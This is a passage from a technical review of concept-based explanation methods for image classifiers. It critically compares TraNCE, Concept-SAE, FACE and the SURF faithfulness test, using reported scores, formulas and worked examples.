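| ResNet-50, macaw | 94.6 | 97.4 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| ResNet-50, eagle | 95.8 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Inception-V3, kelpie | 94.7 | 97.1 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 98.2 |
| Inception-V3, Chihuahua | 92.1 | 96.5 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 99.3 |
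| Inception-V3, macaw | 93.0 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Inception-V3, eagle | 96.8 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.6 |

TraNCE leads in five of the eight cases, by 0.1 to 0.3 points. A linear method leads in the other three.

TraNCE's scores vary by more than these margins. For the kelpie on ResNet-50 with 32 concepts, the paper gives a Faith score of 96.9% in the text, 98.2% in a table of several networks and 98.9% in the comparison above. For the eagle on Inception-V3, the three figures are 96.7%, 98.6% and 99.6%. The lowest figure in each set would put TraNCE behind ICE with NMF. The ± values printed after some scores, such as 96.9 ± 3%, are roughly half the gap between Coherence and Fidelity. They don't come from repeated runs and don't measure this variation.

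The paper also compares TraNCE with heat-map methods such as Grad-CAM, which scored between 56.5% and 67.5% on ResNet-50. Akpudo and colleagues concede that this comparison "may be futile". They compared each method's activations with the classifier's scores, but a heat map marks regions and isn't meant to predict the score. The table may also contain errors, because SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input's features, has exactly the same Fidelity, Coherence and Faith as ACE for three of the four classes on ResNet-50.

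Across six networks and nine classes, TraNCE's Faith scores ranged from 89.8% to 99.0%. Akpudo and colleagues attribute poor results to classes that the network classifies badly. This account is incomplete, because Fidelity compares the explanation with the classifier's output, so a faithful explainer should reproduce a wrong score as accurately as a correct one.

### Noise, warping and rotation

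As a sanity check, Akpudo and colleagues changed the pictures in three ways. They added random noise with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, warped the pictures by increasing amounts, and rotated them by 45, 90 and 180 degrees.

Noise lowered the similarities, the concept weights and the Faith scores. Rotation had little effect. Warping reduced Faith by less than 5%, but it could make the concepts ambiguous and lead to misplaced prototypes. Akpudo and colleagues conclude that TraNCE passes the test because its explanations reflect how the classifier responds to distorted images.

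The warping result also reveals a weakness in the Faith score, which stayed high while the concepts became harder to understand. Because the check leaves the classifier unchanged, it can't show whether an explanation depends on what the classifier has learned, as the randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues can.

### Does the decomposition have to be non-linear?

Akpudo and colleagues claim to prove that a valid decomposition of a feature map "should follow a non-linear reconstruction", but their scores don't support this. CRAFT, the best linear method, uses NMF, and its Fidelity averages 98.1% over the eight cases, compared with 98.2% for TraNCE. ICE with NMF averages 95.1%, so Fidelity differs more between the two NMF methods than between CRAFT and TraNCE.

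If an autoencoder has only linear layers and a squared reconstruction error, its best solution is equivalent to PCA, as *Bayesian Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2023) explains. ICE with PCA is thus close to a linear version of TraNCE, and its average Fidelity is 97.5%. TraNCE's extra 0.7 points may be due to its non-linear layers, but they don't show that linear decompositions are invalid, since a network with 80 times as many weights can often fit the data a little better.

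The method's formulas also weaken the claim. Akpudo and colleagues collect the concept vectors in a table W, with 32 rows and 2,048 columns for ResNet-50, and write the explainer's output as approximately z · W, which has the same form as NMF's product S · P. Either this approximation is good and a linear reconstruction is enough, or it is poor and the rows of W don't describe what the concepts do in the decoder.

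For example, a non-linear decoder might compute one channel as max(0, 2 · ears − grass). Adding one unit of grass leaves the channel at 0 if there are no ears, but lowers it from 2 to 1 if there is one unit of ears. No single number describes grass's effect on this channel, so "grass" has no fixed concept vector. A weight calculated from any fixed vector would be wrong for some pictures.

Akpudo and colleagues write the encoder's output code as z = max(0, W · x + b), where x is a position's feature vector and b is a list of constants. This formula applies one linear step and then sets negative values to zero. The encoder has three layers, so the formula is exact only if there is no non-linear step between them.

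A method can use a non-linear encoder and still keep the concept vectors. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes clustering, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders as versions of one problem. Each approximates the activations by a table of scores multiplied by a table of concept vectors, but under different restrictions. In a sparse autoencoder, any neural network may compute the scores, while the reconstruction remains a weighted sum of the concept vectors. Fel and colleagues want to keep the reconstruction linear because linearity makes the concepts easier to interpret.

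Reading concepts from a layer's features can require a non-linear step even when the features are a simple sum of concept vectors. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and allows negative values, and three concepts point in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, the features are (1, 0). Taking their dot product with each direction gives the scores 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the other two concepts seem to be present in negative amounts. Setting negative scores to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which is correct.

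Representing more concepts in a layer than it has dimensions is known as superposition. *FastCAV* (2025) cites many studies of how networks encode concepts as directions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) bases its explanations on the linear representation hypothesis, which assumes that networks encode concepts this way. The evidence on near and distant cars shows that one direction isn't always enough to represent a human concept. Several directions may be enough, and combining them would still be a linear reconstruction.

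Non-linear methods may have more to offer at earlier layers, where the rest of the classifier is not linear. Akpudo and colleagues applied TraNCE there and found that Faith fell. Increasing the number of concepts from 8 to 32 raised Faith only slightly. However, they compared TraNCE with ICE and CRAFT at the last convolutional layer, where a linear decomposition splits the class score exactly.

### Does better reconstruction make a better explanation?

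Earlier comparisons of linear methods suggest it need not. The table combines two studies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The first two columns of results come from Fel and colleagues, who used ten classes with 16,000 images each. Instability measures how much the concepts change when a method learns them from different subsets of the images. The last column comes from Zhang and colleagues' matching test, in which random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

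| Method | Reconstruction error | Instability | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.38 | 37.8% |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.14 | 74.4% |
| Clustering | 0.66 | 0.08 | 66.3% |

PCA reconstructs the features best, but its concepts are the least stable and the hardest to recognise. NMF's lead over clustering in the last column may be due to chance, but the gap between PCA and the other two methods is statistically clear. On Inception-V3, people correctly matched 62.6% of NMF's concepts and 40.0% of PCA's.

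Fel and colleagues' account of PCA helps explain the difference. PCA looks for the directions in which the features vary most, so it can overlook a dog's head if the head appears in every picture of the class. It also requires its concept vectors to be at right angles to each other, which may not suit the features of a single class. Both properties help PCA summarise variation efficiently, but the resulting concepts don't necessarily match the parts into which people would divide a dog.

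ICE with PCA has a higher Faith score than ICE with NMF in all eight cases, including those from the two networks on which people found NMF's concepts much easier to match. A method can therefore score higher on Faith with concepts that are harder to understand. Akpudo and colleagues didn't test TraNCE's concepts with people, so its small lead in Faith doesn't show whether its explanations are better or worse than CRAFT's.

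The score also doesn't detect repeated concepts. The Bessel display, which Akpudo and colleagues present as a remedy for duplicates, can't change which concepts the autoencoder has learned. When they counted concepts whose weights differed enough from one another, they found only 15 to 24 out of 32, depending on the network and class. They describe the rest as duplicated, ambiguous or complex and report that these didn't affect the Faith scores.

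TraNCE's stability across training runs is also untested. Akpudo and colleagues criticise NMF because its random starting point can lead to different concepts in every run. A variational autoencoder also starts from random weights, and it adds random noise to the code throughout training. Training TraNCE twice on the same kelpie images might produce two sets of concepts that have equally high Faith scores but give different explanations of why the classifier labelled a dog a kelpie.

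## Concept-SAE: an autoencoder with named concepts

Someone who wants to know whether a classifier represents beards might train TraNCE on portraits and get 32 concepts, none of which is a beard. *Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by starting from a list of named concepts. It trains one part of an autoencoder to find those concepts and another part, a sparse autoencoder, to represent everything else.

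### Sparse autoencoders

SRAE compresses 4,096 numbers into five. In contrast, a sparse autoencoder usually has a code with more entries than its input, but only a few are active at once. FaCT uses a sparse autoencoder.

A common version computes the code z and the reconstruction ĥ from a feature vector h:

z = max(0, W · h + b)

ĥ = D · z

Each column of D is a concept vector, and the whole table D is known as the dictionary. The loss, given in *Discover-then-Name* (2024) among others, adds a penalty on the code to the reconstruction error:

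L = |ĥ − h|² + λ Σₖ |zₖ|

Suppose a layer has two channels and the dictionary has three concept vectors: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The features (1, 1) are the sum of the first two vectors, but they are also about 1.41 times the third. Both codes rebuild the features, but the entries of the first add up to 2 and those of the second to 1.41, so the penalty is lower for the second code, which uses a single concept. This keeps explanations short. However, if ears and stripes often occur together, the autoencoder may learn a vector for "striped ears" and use it instead of the two concepts.

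*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that older methods search for the code separately for each input, which takes too long for large networks. An encoder computes the code in one step. Gorton could therefore train sparse autoencoders on 5 billion feature vectors from a convolutional network, sampling ten positions per picture (*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, 2024).

The long code can represent rare patterns that a code of five numbers would have to drop. However, the Kempner Institute's *Archetypal SAEs* reports that two identical sparse autoencoders trained on the same data can learn very different dictionaries. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close counterpart in another run, where the best match had a cosine similarity of 0.58.

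The concepts also have no names at first. *Discover-then-Name* assigns names afterwards with CLIP, a network that places pictures and text in the same space, but it can only name concepts the autoencoder has learned. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders in large vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, often lacked the concepts users wanted.

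### Labels from other models

Concept-SAE needs two labels for every concept in every picture, one for whether the concept is present and one for where it is. Labeling more than a million ImageNet pictures by hand would take a very long time, so other models produce the labels.

Ding and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a language model, to list concepts that several classes share and that a segmentation model can outline. For CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity portraits, this gave 37 concepts, including "mustache", "thin lips" and "adam's apple". The ImageNet list covers animals, plants, objects and backgrounds. It contains "sharp teeth" twice and some concepts that are hard to judge from a photograph, such as "slippery surface" and "lashing tail".

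ClipSeg, a segmentation model that accepts text prompts, then marks where each concept appears. A vision-language model labels each concept as present or absent, and if the label is "absent", the method sets the whole mask to zero. This removes regions that ClipSeg marks by mistake in pictures without the concept. But a wrong "absent" label also erases a correct mask, as could happen if the vision-language model fails to detect a short beard.

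### From features to scores and back

Training has three stages, and the classifier stays unchanged throughout. In the first stage, the concept tokenizer learns to predict both labels from the features of one layer. For each concept i, it combines the features into a vector zᵢ and computes an existence score sᵢ and a mask mᵢ:

sᵢ = σ(zᵢ · wᵢ + bᵢ)

mᵢ = zᵢ · Vᵢ + cᵢ

As in MACE, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With S and M as the labels for presence and position, the loss is:

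L = λ₁ |S − s|² + λ₂ |M − m|² + λ₃ |W_merge|₁

The last term penalises the weights that combine the features, so that each concept draws on only a few channels or image patches.

In the second stage, the tokenizer stays fixed while a concept aggregator learns to rebuild the features from the scores and masks. The aggregator multiplies each mask by its score, so a mask of (0, 0.8, 0.6) becomes (0, 0.72, 0.54) with a score of 0.9 and (0, 0.08, 0.06) with a score of 0.1. Another penalty encourages each concept to contribute to the same channels from which the tokenizer read it.

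A score and a mask can't describe a beard in full, and the list has no names for clothes or backgrounds. The third stage therefore trains a free tokenizer and a free aggregator to supply what is missing:

L = λ₁ |ĥ_free + ĥ_concept − h|² + λ₂ |z_free|₁

Here z_free is the output of the free tokenizer. It covers only 36 unnamed concepts, far fewer than FaCT's thousands. Ding and colleagues searched manually and found that some of the 36 respond to recognisable patterns.

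The Concept-SAE paper describes the named and free parts as orthogonal, but none of the losses requires this. Suppose a beard adds 4 to a channel and the concept aggregator restores only 3. The free part can supply the missing 1, so some information about beards ends up there. Training the named part first limits this leakage but doesn't prevent it.

### What the existence score measures

PACE can compare an embedding with a concept vector without any labels, but someone has to choose a threshold and work out what the vector stands for. An existence score belongs to a named concept and estimates how often the vision-language model would apply that label to pictures with similar features. If the model labels 7 out of 10 such pictures "beard", a score of 0.7 gives the lowest average squared error, 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a score of 1. A score above 0.5 therefore means that the model would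 probably apply the label.

The score can still miss some forms of a concept. The published formulas suggest that all steps before σ are linear. If so, the score has the same limits as the single vectors that Net2Vec learns from human labels, and it couldn't separate the near and distant cars in the earlier example from the truck and the empty road.

Ding and colleagues interpret the score as the probability that the classifier represents the concept internally. But the tokenizer is trained on labels that describe the picture, so it will use any pattern in the features that predicts those labels. In portraits, beards appear almost only on men, so features for a square jaw might raise the "beard" score of a clean-shaven man. A layer may also contain enough information to detect beards even if the later layers don't use it. Training the same tokenizer on a network with random weights would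 show how much the scores depend on what the classifier has learned.

Images that break up the usual combinations would help detect such shortcuts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) mentions SUB, a dataset of bird images based on CUB with selected concepts replaced. If a bird has an unusual wing colour for its species, a good score should depend on the colour, not the species.

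Training a presence detector doesn't always require labels. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses the activations of an unsupervised sparse autoencoder to predict which concepts a picture contains and reports an F1 score of 0.72. F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of occurrences that the method finds. This approach works only for concepts the autoencoder happens to learn.

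### When the labels are wrong

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares machine-generated concept labels with human ones. On CelebA, the best of three models was the vision-language model LLaVA, with an average precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions, reached 0.97 and 0.90 on CUB's birds but only 0.56 and 0.54 on CelebA. Label quality therefore depends on both the model and the pictures. Concept-SAE has its own concept list, so its error rate may differ.

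Debole and colleagues used such labels to train concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts and then predict the class from those concepts alone. On CelebA, the models predicted the dataset's binary gender label with an F1 score of 0.95, whether the concept labels came from LLaVA or from humans. The AUC of the concepts, which measures how well their scores rank pictures with the concept above those without it, was only 0.51 with LLaVA's labels, compared with 0.75 with human labels. A classifier can thus make correct predictions from concepts that don't match their names.

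Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of wrong labels more directly in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* by flipping concept labels at random. With 40% of CUB's concept labels flipped, average concept accuracy fell from 96.5% to 85.4%, but class accuracy fell much further, from 74.3% to 4.0%. The damage was concentrated in the roughly 23% of concepts that lost more accuracy than average. These were predicted correctly only 39.6% of the time, compared with 98.6% for the rest. In 189 of the 200 bird classes, the five most influential concepts all belonged to this group.

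Wrong labels are harder to notice in Concept-SAE than in a bottleneck model, where they can lower class accuracy. Concept-SAE leaves the classifier unchanged, so wrong labels don't affect its accuracy.

A vision-language model's mistakes also tend to follow a pattern. Random mistakes partly cancel out over many pictures, but if the model often labels the shadow under a chin as a beard, the tokenizer learns to do the same. If the classifier then labels a woman as male, the explanation might show a high "beard" score and a mask over the shadow. A user would conclude that the classifier had mistaken the shadow for a beard, when the mistake came from the vision-language model.

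Ding and colleagues acknowledge that noisy labels can lead to wrong interpretations, and expect the problem to shrink as labelling models improve. Another remedy is to have experts label a small part of the data and combine their labels with the machine's, as *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) does for bottleneck models. Ding and colleagues also note that their mask-based method suits objects with a clear location better than textures or abstract concepts, yet their ImageNet list includes "rough texture" and "matte finish".

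### Reconstruction and detection

Ding and colleagues tested Concept-SAE on ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and on the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They trained one ResNet-18 to predict CelebA's gender label and another to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used the transformer, which was pretrained on a large collection of captioned pictures, for both tasks without further training.

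They illustrate the full reconstruction with example feature maps. For the named part, they measure how much better it rebuilds the face than the background:

localisation ratio = error in the background / error on the face

All the CelebA concepts describe faces, so a high ratio is desirable. In three of ResNet-18's shallower layers, Concept-SAE's ratio was between 1.40 and 1.47. A comparison method that represents each concept with two learned embeddings scored between 0.98 and 1.02. But that method learned only from presence labels, so Concept-SAE's advantage may come from the masks rather than the rest of its design. The ratio also doesn't measure the size of the errors, since errors of 0.7 and 0.5 give the same ratio as errors of 7 and 5.

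Ding and colleagues also tested whether concept scores are more uncertain when the prediction is wrong, using entropy to measure uncertainty. The entropy of a single score is 0.69 when the score is 0.5 and about 0.06 when it is 0.01. Average entropy was higher for misclassified pictures in every layer they tested, but the differences were small. In the three deepest ResNet-18 layers they tested on ImageNet, average entropy was between 0.17 and 0.19, and the largest increase was 0.015. Such a difference can identify individual mistakes only if entropy varies very little between pictures. High entropy may also mean that the tokenizer is uncertain, even if the classifier isn't.

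Ding and colleagues also measured how far adversarial pictures, which contain small changes designed to cause a wrong prediction, shifted the concept scores in each layer. They then retrained one layer at a time for two epochs on a mix of original and adversarial pictures, expecting the layers with the largest shifts to benefit most. The table shows accuracy on adversarial pictures. The last column, calculated from the published results, gives the rank correlation between a layer's shift and its gain in accuracy.

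| Network and data | Before | Best single layer | All layers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CelebA | 70.1% | 87.7% | 93.3% | 0.93 |
| ResNet-18, CelebA | 39.8% | 68.1% | 80.5% | 0.94 |
| Transformer, ImageNet | 11.8% | 29.8% | 35.0% | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 9.5% | 17.3% | 34.7% | 0.83 |

The correlations support the prediction, although each covers only six or seven layers. In ResNet-18, layer size could also explain the correlation. The shifts mostly grow with depth, but so does the size of the layers. Layer 17 has 64 times as many weights as layer 5, so retraining it can change more. This doesn't apply to the transformer, whose layers are all the same size. Ranking the layers by the plain distance between their original and adversarial features could show whether the named concepts add anything.

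### Adding a beard

*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats a network's concepts as hypotheses to test. With Concept-SAE, a user can run such tests by changing a concept's score, rebuilding the features and running the rest of the classifier on them to get a new prediction.

Ding and colleagues tried this on misclassified CelebA portraits. Men whom the classifier had labelled as female often had low scores for "beard", "mustache" and "adam's apple". They set the scores for "beard" and "adam's apple" to 1 for men and 0 for women. They report that these edits corrected predictions, and that edits to deeper layers worked better in the transformer, while edits to both shallow and deep layers worked well in ResNet-18. They chart the results by layer but describe no control edit.

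The experiment needs controls because the task has only two answers and every picture started with the wrong one, so any change of prediction counts as a correction. If the rebuilt features were so poor that the classifier guessed at random, half the mistakes would disappear without any edit. One control would pass the unedited scores through the aggregator. If that corrected 40% of the pictures and the beard edit corrected 70%, only the 30-point difference could be due to the edit. Changing an unrelated score, such as "freckles", by the same amount would show whether the choice of concept matters.

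The edit tests whether the classifier uses the rebuilt beard features as evidence for "male". Even with good controls, a successful edit wouldn't show that a missing beard caused the mistake. Many misclassified men may be clean-shaven, and adding a beard could push the prediction towards "male" whatever had caused the error.

The masks also complicate the edit. The tokenizer learns to predict an empty mask when a picture has no beard, and multiplying an empty mask by a score of 1 instead of 0 changes nothing. Raising the score can therefore work only if the predicted mask isn't quite empty or the score also reaches the aggregator separately.

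A concept that is easy to detect may be hard to control. Kulkarni and colleagues found that most entries in the sparse autoencoders they studied were hard to interpret, had little effect on the output when edited, or both. Wrong training labels also make edits less effective. Park and colleagues replaced every concept prediction in a bottleneck model with the correct value and measured class accuracy on CUB. Accuracy rose to 99.8% for the model trained with clean labels, but reached only 53.1% for the model trained with 40% of the labels flipped, which is less than the clean model achieved without any corrections.

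## FACE and surrogate tests: does the explanation match the classifier?

Several of the tests above rebuild a classifier's features from concepts and pass the rebuilt features through the remaining layers. These tests are informative only if the rebuilt features lead to the same prediction as the originals. A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee this.

### Small errors that change the prediction

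Suppose a classifier distinguishes foxes from wolves using two features, "ears" and "grass". The fox score is 10 × ears + grass, and the wolf score is 9 + grass. The table compares a picture's original features with two reconstructions.

| | Ears, grass | Squared error | Fox score | Wolf score | Probability of "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 5) | – | 15 | 14 | 0.73 |
| Reconstruction A | (0.8, 5) | 0.04 | 13 | 14 | 0.27 |
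| Reconstruction B | (1, 2) | 9 | 12 | 11 | 0.73 |

Reconstruction A has a squared error of only 0.04, but it changes the classifier's prediction from "fox" to "wolf". Reconstruction B has 225 times the error and leaves both probabilities unchanged, because grass adds the same amount to both scores. The effect of an error also depends on the size of the classifier's weights. If all the weights and the constant 9 were doubled, Reconstruction A would lower the probability of "fox" from 0.88 to 0.12.

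Bhusal and colleagues looked for such failures in ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. For pictures that the network had classified correctly, they replaced the features with reconstructions. With CRAFT's reconstructions, only 40% of the "train" pictures from COCO kept their label. For "English springer", a dog breed, the reconstructions from CRAFT and ICE kept the right label but shifted the probabilities considerably.

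### A second term for NMF

FACE (Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction), which Bhusal and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, adds the prediction to the objective of NMF. Like CRAFT, it factorises a table V of crop activations for one class at a time. It looks for non-negative concept scores S and concept vectors P that minimise:

½ |V − S · P|² + λ · KL(h(V) ‖ h(S · P))

Here h turns features into class probabilities, and λ weights the second term. The KL divergence is the one in MACE's loss with its arguments swapped, so the original probabilities come first.

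In the example, the KL divergence is 0.46 for reconstruction A and 0 for B, so the objective is 0.02 + 0.46λ for A and 4.5 for B. B has the lower objective only if λ is above about 9.7. Below that, FACE would still favor A, even though A changes the prediction.

The usual update rules for NMF don't work with the KL term, so FACE uses gradient descent and sets any negative entry to zero after each step. It stops when the total loss changes by less than 0.001. For 1,500 images of one class, the whole process took about half a minute on a single graphics card, including preparation.

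### What the bound guarantees

Bhusal and colleagues support the KL term with Pinsker's inequality. If p and q are the class probabilities from the original and the rebuilt features, then:

Σ |p − q| ≤ √(2 · KL(p ‖ q))

The inequality holds for any network and any set of concepts, provided that p and q are probability distributions and the KL divergence uses natural logarithms. For reconstruction A, the probabilities differ by 0.92 in total, and the bound is 0.96.

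The bound also shows when a reconstruction can't change the top class. Another class can overtake it only if the total difference is at least as large as the gap between their probabilities. With a KL divergence of 0.22, the bound is 0.66, so the top class stays the same if it leads every other class by more than 0.66. At a divergence of 2 or more, the bound is uninformative because the total difference can never exceed 2.

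FACE doesn't guarantee a particular value for the KL divergence in the bound, which depends on how training turns out. The divergence can also be high for individual images even when the average is low. The bound covers only the replacement of the features by S · P. It doesn't show that FACE ranks the concepts correctly, since their importance is computed afterwards from Sobol indices.

Bhusal and colleagues also argue that the KL term makes the classifier behave almost linearly in the concept space. This doesn't follow from the bound, which compares two sets of probabilities at one point, because linearity depends on how the probabilities change around it. The curvature of the softmax step at that point depends on the probabilities, which FACE is designed to preserve.

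### Results on ImageNet, COCO and CelebA

The main experiments use 10,000 pictures from ten ImageNet classes, 5,000 from five COCO classes and 4,000 from four CelebA classes, such as "gray hair" and "wearing hat". Bhusal and colleagues kept only correctly classified pictures, so the results don't cover explanations of mistakes. Every method learned 25 concepts per class.

The table gives the KL divergence, where lower is better, and a deletion score, where higher is better. To compute the deletion score, Bhusal and colleagues set the concepts to zero one after another, starting with the most important, and measured how far accuracy fell on average. The score can't exceed 0.96 with 25 concepts.

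| Data and network | KL, ICE | KL, CRAFT | KL, FACE | Deletion, ICE | Deletion, CRAFT | Deletion, FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 | 0.346 | 0.646 | 0.882 |
| COCO, ResNet-34 | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 | 0.632 | 0.691 | 0.894 |
| COCO, MobileNetV2 | 0.631 | 0.793 | 0.296 | 0.485 | 0.571 | 0.905 |
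| CelebA, ResNet-34 | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 | 0.365 | 0.604 | 0.635 |
| CelebA, MobileNetV2 | 0.121 | 0.160 | 0.022 | 0.385 | 0.592 | 0.649 |

FACE did best in every row on both measures, and again when Bhusal and colleagues started from an empty representation and added the most important concepts first. ICE had the lowest reconstruction error in all six settings but never the lowest KL divergence, which supports the argument that the two measure different things.

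It is less clear that the KL term causes FACE's lead. When Bhusal and colleagues varied the term's weight, λ, on ImageNet with ResNet-34, the KL divergence was 0.302 for every value from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵. It was higher at every larger value they tried, reaching 1.74 at 10⁵. A weight of 10⁻²⁵ is effectively zero, so the term apparently did nothing at 10⁻⁵ either. At 10⁻⁵, a divergence of 0.3 adds 0.000003 to the loss, far below the 0.001 at which training stops. They used this weight for ImageNet and COCO when they varied the number of concepts.

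The 0.302 is also higher than the 0.220 in the table and CRAFT's 0.240, although the network, the number of pictures and the number of concepts are the same. These results are hard to reconcile with another experiment. When Bhusal and colleagues swapped p and q in the KL term, the divergence rose from 0.220 to 0.279, which shouldn't happen if the term has no effect.

Other differences between the methods could explain part of FACE's lead. FACE starts from a structured first guess instead of random numbers. For ImageNet's golf class, this lowered its KL divergence from 1.49 to 0.09 and raised its deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92. FACE also has a lower reconstruction error than CRAFT in four of the six settings. CRAFT minimises only that error, so FACE could not have a lower one if both methods factorised the same table and found the best solution. Running FACE with λ = 0, which removes the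 KL term, would separate that term's effect from the other differences. The evidence for the term is strongest on CelebA, where Bhusal and colleagues found that a λ of about 10⁵ helped.

The high deletion scores may also arise because one concept dominates each explanation. Bhusal and colleagues measure how concentrated the importance is with the Gini index. With 25 concepts, the index is 0.96 if one concept has all the importance and 0.92 if two share it equally. FACE scored 0.947 on COCO with ResNet-34, so the most important concept must have at least 84% of the importance on average. Deleting such a concept ruins the prediction, and adding it back restores most of it. But an explanation with one dominant concept resembles the useless solution that SRAE is designed to avoid, in which a concept copies the class score.

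Bhusal and colleagues count this concentration as an advantage because short explanations are easier to understand. They didn't test this with users, which they acknowledge as a limitation. For "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept showed hair, while FACE's showed parts of the face. The researchers conclude that the network relies on the face, but a user would want to see the prediction change when only the face changes.

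### Turning the explanation back into scores

FACE's KL divergence tests the reconstructed features, but users see concepts and their importance. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, propose to test what the user sees. Their paper appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026. It defines faithfulness with a surrogate, a rule s that turns an explanation back into the classifier's outputs:

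error = average of d(φ(X), s(E(X))) over all pictures X

Here φ(X) is the classifier's output for picture X, E(X) is the explanation, and d is a distance. An error of zero means the explanation, read with this rule, reproduces the classifier completely.

The result depends on both s and d. Suppose an explanation lists "ears" with a presence of 2 and an importance of 3, and "grass" with a presence and importance of 1. A surrogate that multiplies presence by importance and adds the products gives a score of 7, while one that uses only the strongest concept gives 6. If the classifier's score is 7, the same explanation matches it exactly under the first rule but is off by 1 under the second.

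Kumar and Ahuja therefore set three requirements. The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it represents the calculation a person makes to connect the concepts to the prediction. The surrogate should also use every part of the explanation, including the importances. The distance should cover all classes, not just the predicted one.

They reject deletion tests. Almost every method has its own version of these tests. ACE, for example, paints the concept's pixels grey, while CRAFT sets the concept's score to zero. Either change may not remove the concept completely, or may affect other concepts too. The altered input may also be unlike ordinary pictures, as in MACE's masking test. Kumar and Ahuja point to an attack that changes a model's behaviour only on such unnatural inputs, which hides the features the model uses on real ones.

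This criticism is weaker for FACE's deletions because only one linear layer follows the features. Removing a concept changes each class score by a fixed amount, so the classifier can't respond erratically. But the resulting mixture of concepts may still be one that no real image produces.

The tests introduced with ICE and ConceptSHAP already use surrogates. The ICE test applies the last layer to the rebuilt features, and the ConceptSHAP test uses a small trained network to rebuild them. Kumar and Ahuja object that both are too complex for a person to follow, ignore the importances, and measure errors for only one class.

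The objection about complexity is less convincing for ICE. Kumar and Ahuja count 614,000 arithmetic operations for its surrogate and 200 for theirs, with one concept for each of about 100 classes. But most of ICE's operations multiply the concept vectors by the classifier's weights, which is only done once. In the earlier ape example, this gave 2 for fur and 0.5 for leaves, which a person can work with.

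### SURF

Kumar and Ahuja call their own test Surrogate Faithfulness, or SURF. For each class i, its surrogate multiplies the presence of each concept by its importance and adds the products:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ · presenceᵢₖ

This copies the form of the classifier's last layer. Suppose the weights for a class are (3, 4), which is a vector of length 5. The perfect explanation has one concept vector, (0.6, 0.8), with an importance of 5. For the features (2, 1), the presence is 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2, and the score is 5 · 2 = 10, the same as 3 · 2 + 4 · 1. (The classifier's constant for the class is added at the end.)

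SURF uses two distances. The first is the average absolute error of the class scores over all classes. The second compares the class probabilities:

probability error = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ|

If the classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the probability error is 0.2. This is the share of the probability that would have to move between classes to make the two sets equal. Pinsker's inequality bounds the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice this error.

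Neither the score error nor the probability error fully measures how well the surrogate matches the classifier. If the surrogate adds 5 to every class score, the score error is 5 even though the probabilities stay the same. If it gets the predicted class right but mixes up a hundred very unlikely classes, the score error rises and the probability error hardly changes.

### Random explanations

Faithfulness tests can't be checked against a known correct score, so Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. The first is the perfect explanation, taken from the weights of the last layer. The second keeps its concept vectors but replaces the importances with random numbers, and the third uses random concept vectors and random importances. A sound test should give each explanation a worse score than the one before it.

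The classifier was a ResNet-50 adapted to Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object. "Same class" is the share of pictures for which the surrogate and the classifier predict the same top class.

| Test and measure | Perfect | Random importances | All random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's test, same class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| ICE's test, same class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
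| SURF, same class | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF, score error | 0 | 2.70 | 3.17 |
| SURF, probability error | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

Only SURF ranks the explanations in the correct order. ConceptSHAP's test rates the random explanation far above the perfect one. ICE's test detects random concept vectors but not random importances, because it doesn't use importances.

The check favored SURF, since the perfect explanation has the form that SURF's surrogate assumes. It shows that SURF is sensitive to randomness, but real explanations differ in subtler ways. SURF's probability error, for instance, differs little between the second and third explanations, although the second still gives the right class for 97.5% of the pictures.

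The reason is probably the scale of the surrogate's scores. Suppose one of 101 classes has a score of 10 and the others have 0, so its probability is 0.995. A surrogate that outputs a tenth of every score keeps the order of the classes, but the probability of the top class falls to 0.026. The probability error is then 0.97, close to the maximum. This shrinkage doesn't matter to a user who only wants to know which concepts matter most, but it makes the surrogate nearly useless for recovering the probability.

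### The ranking of methods

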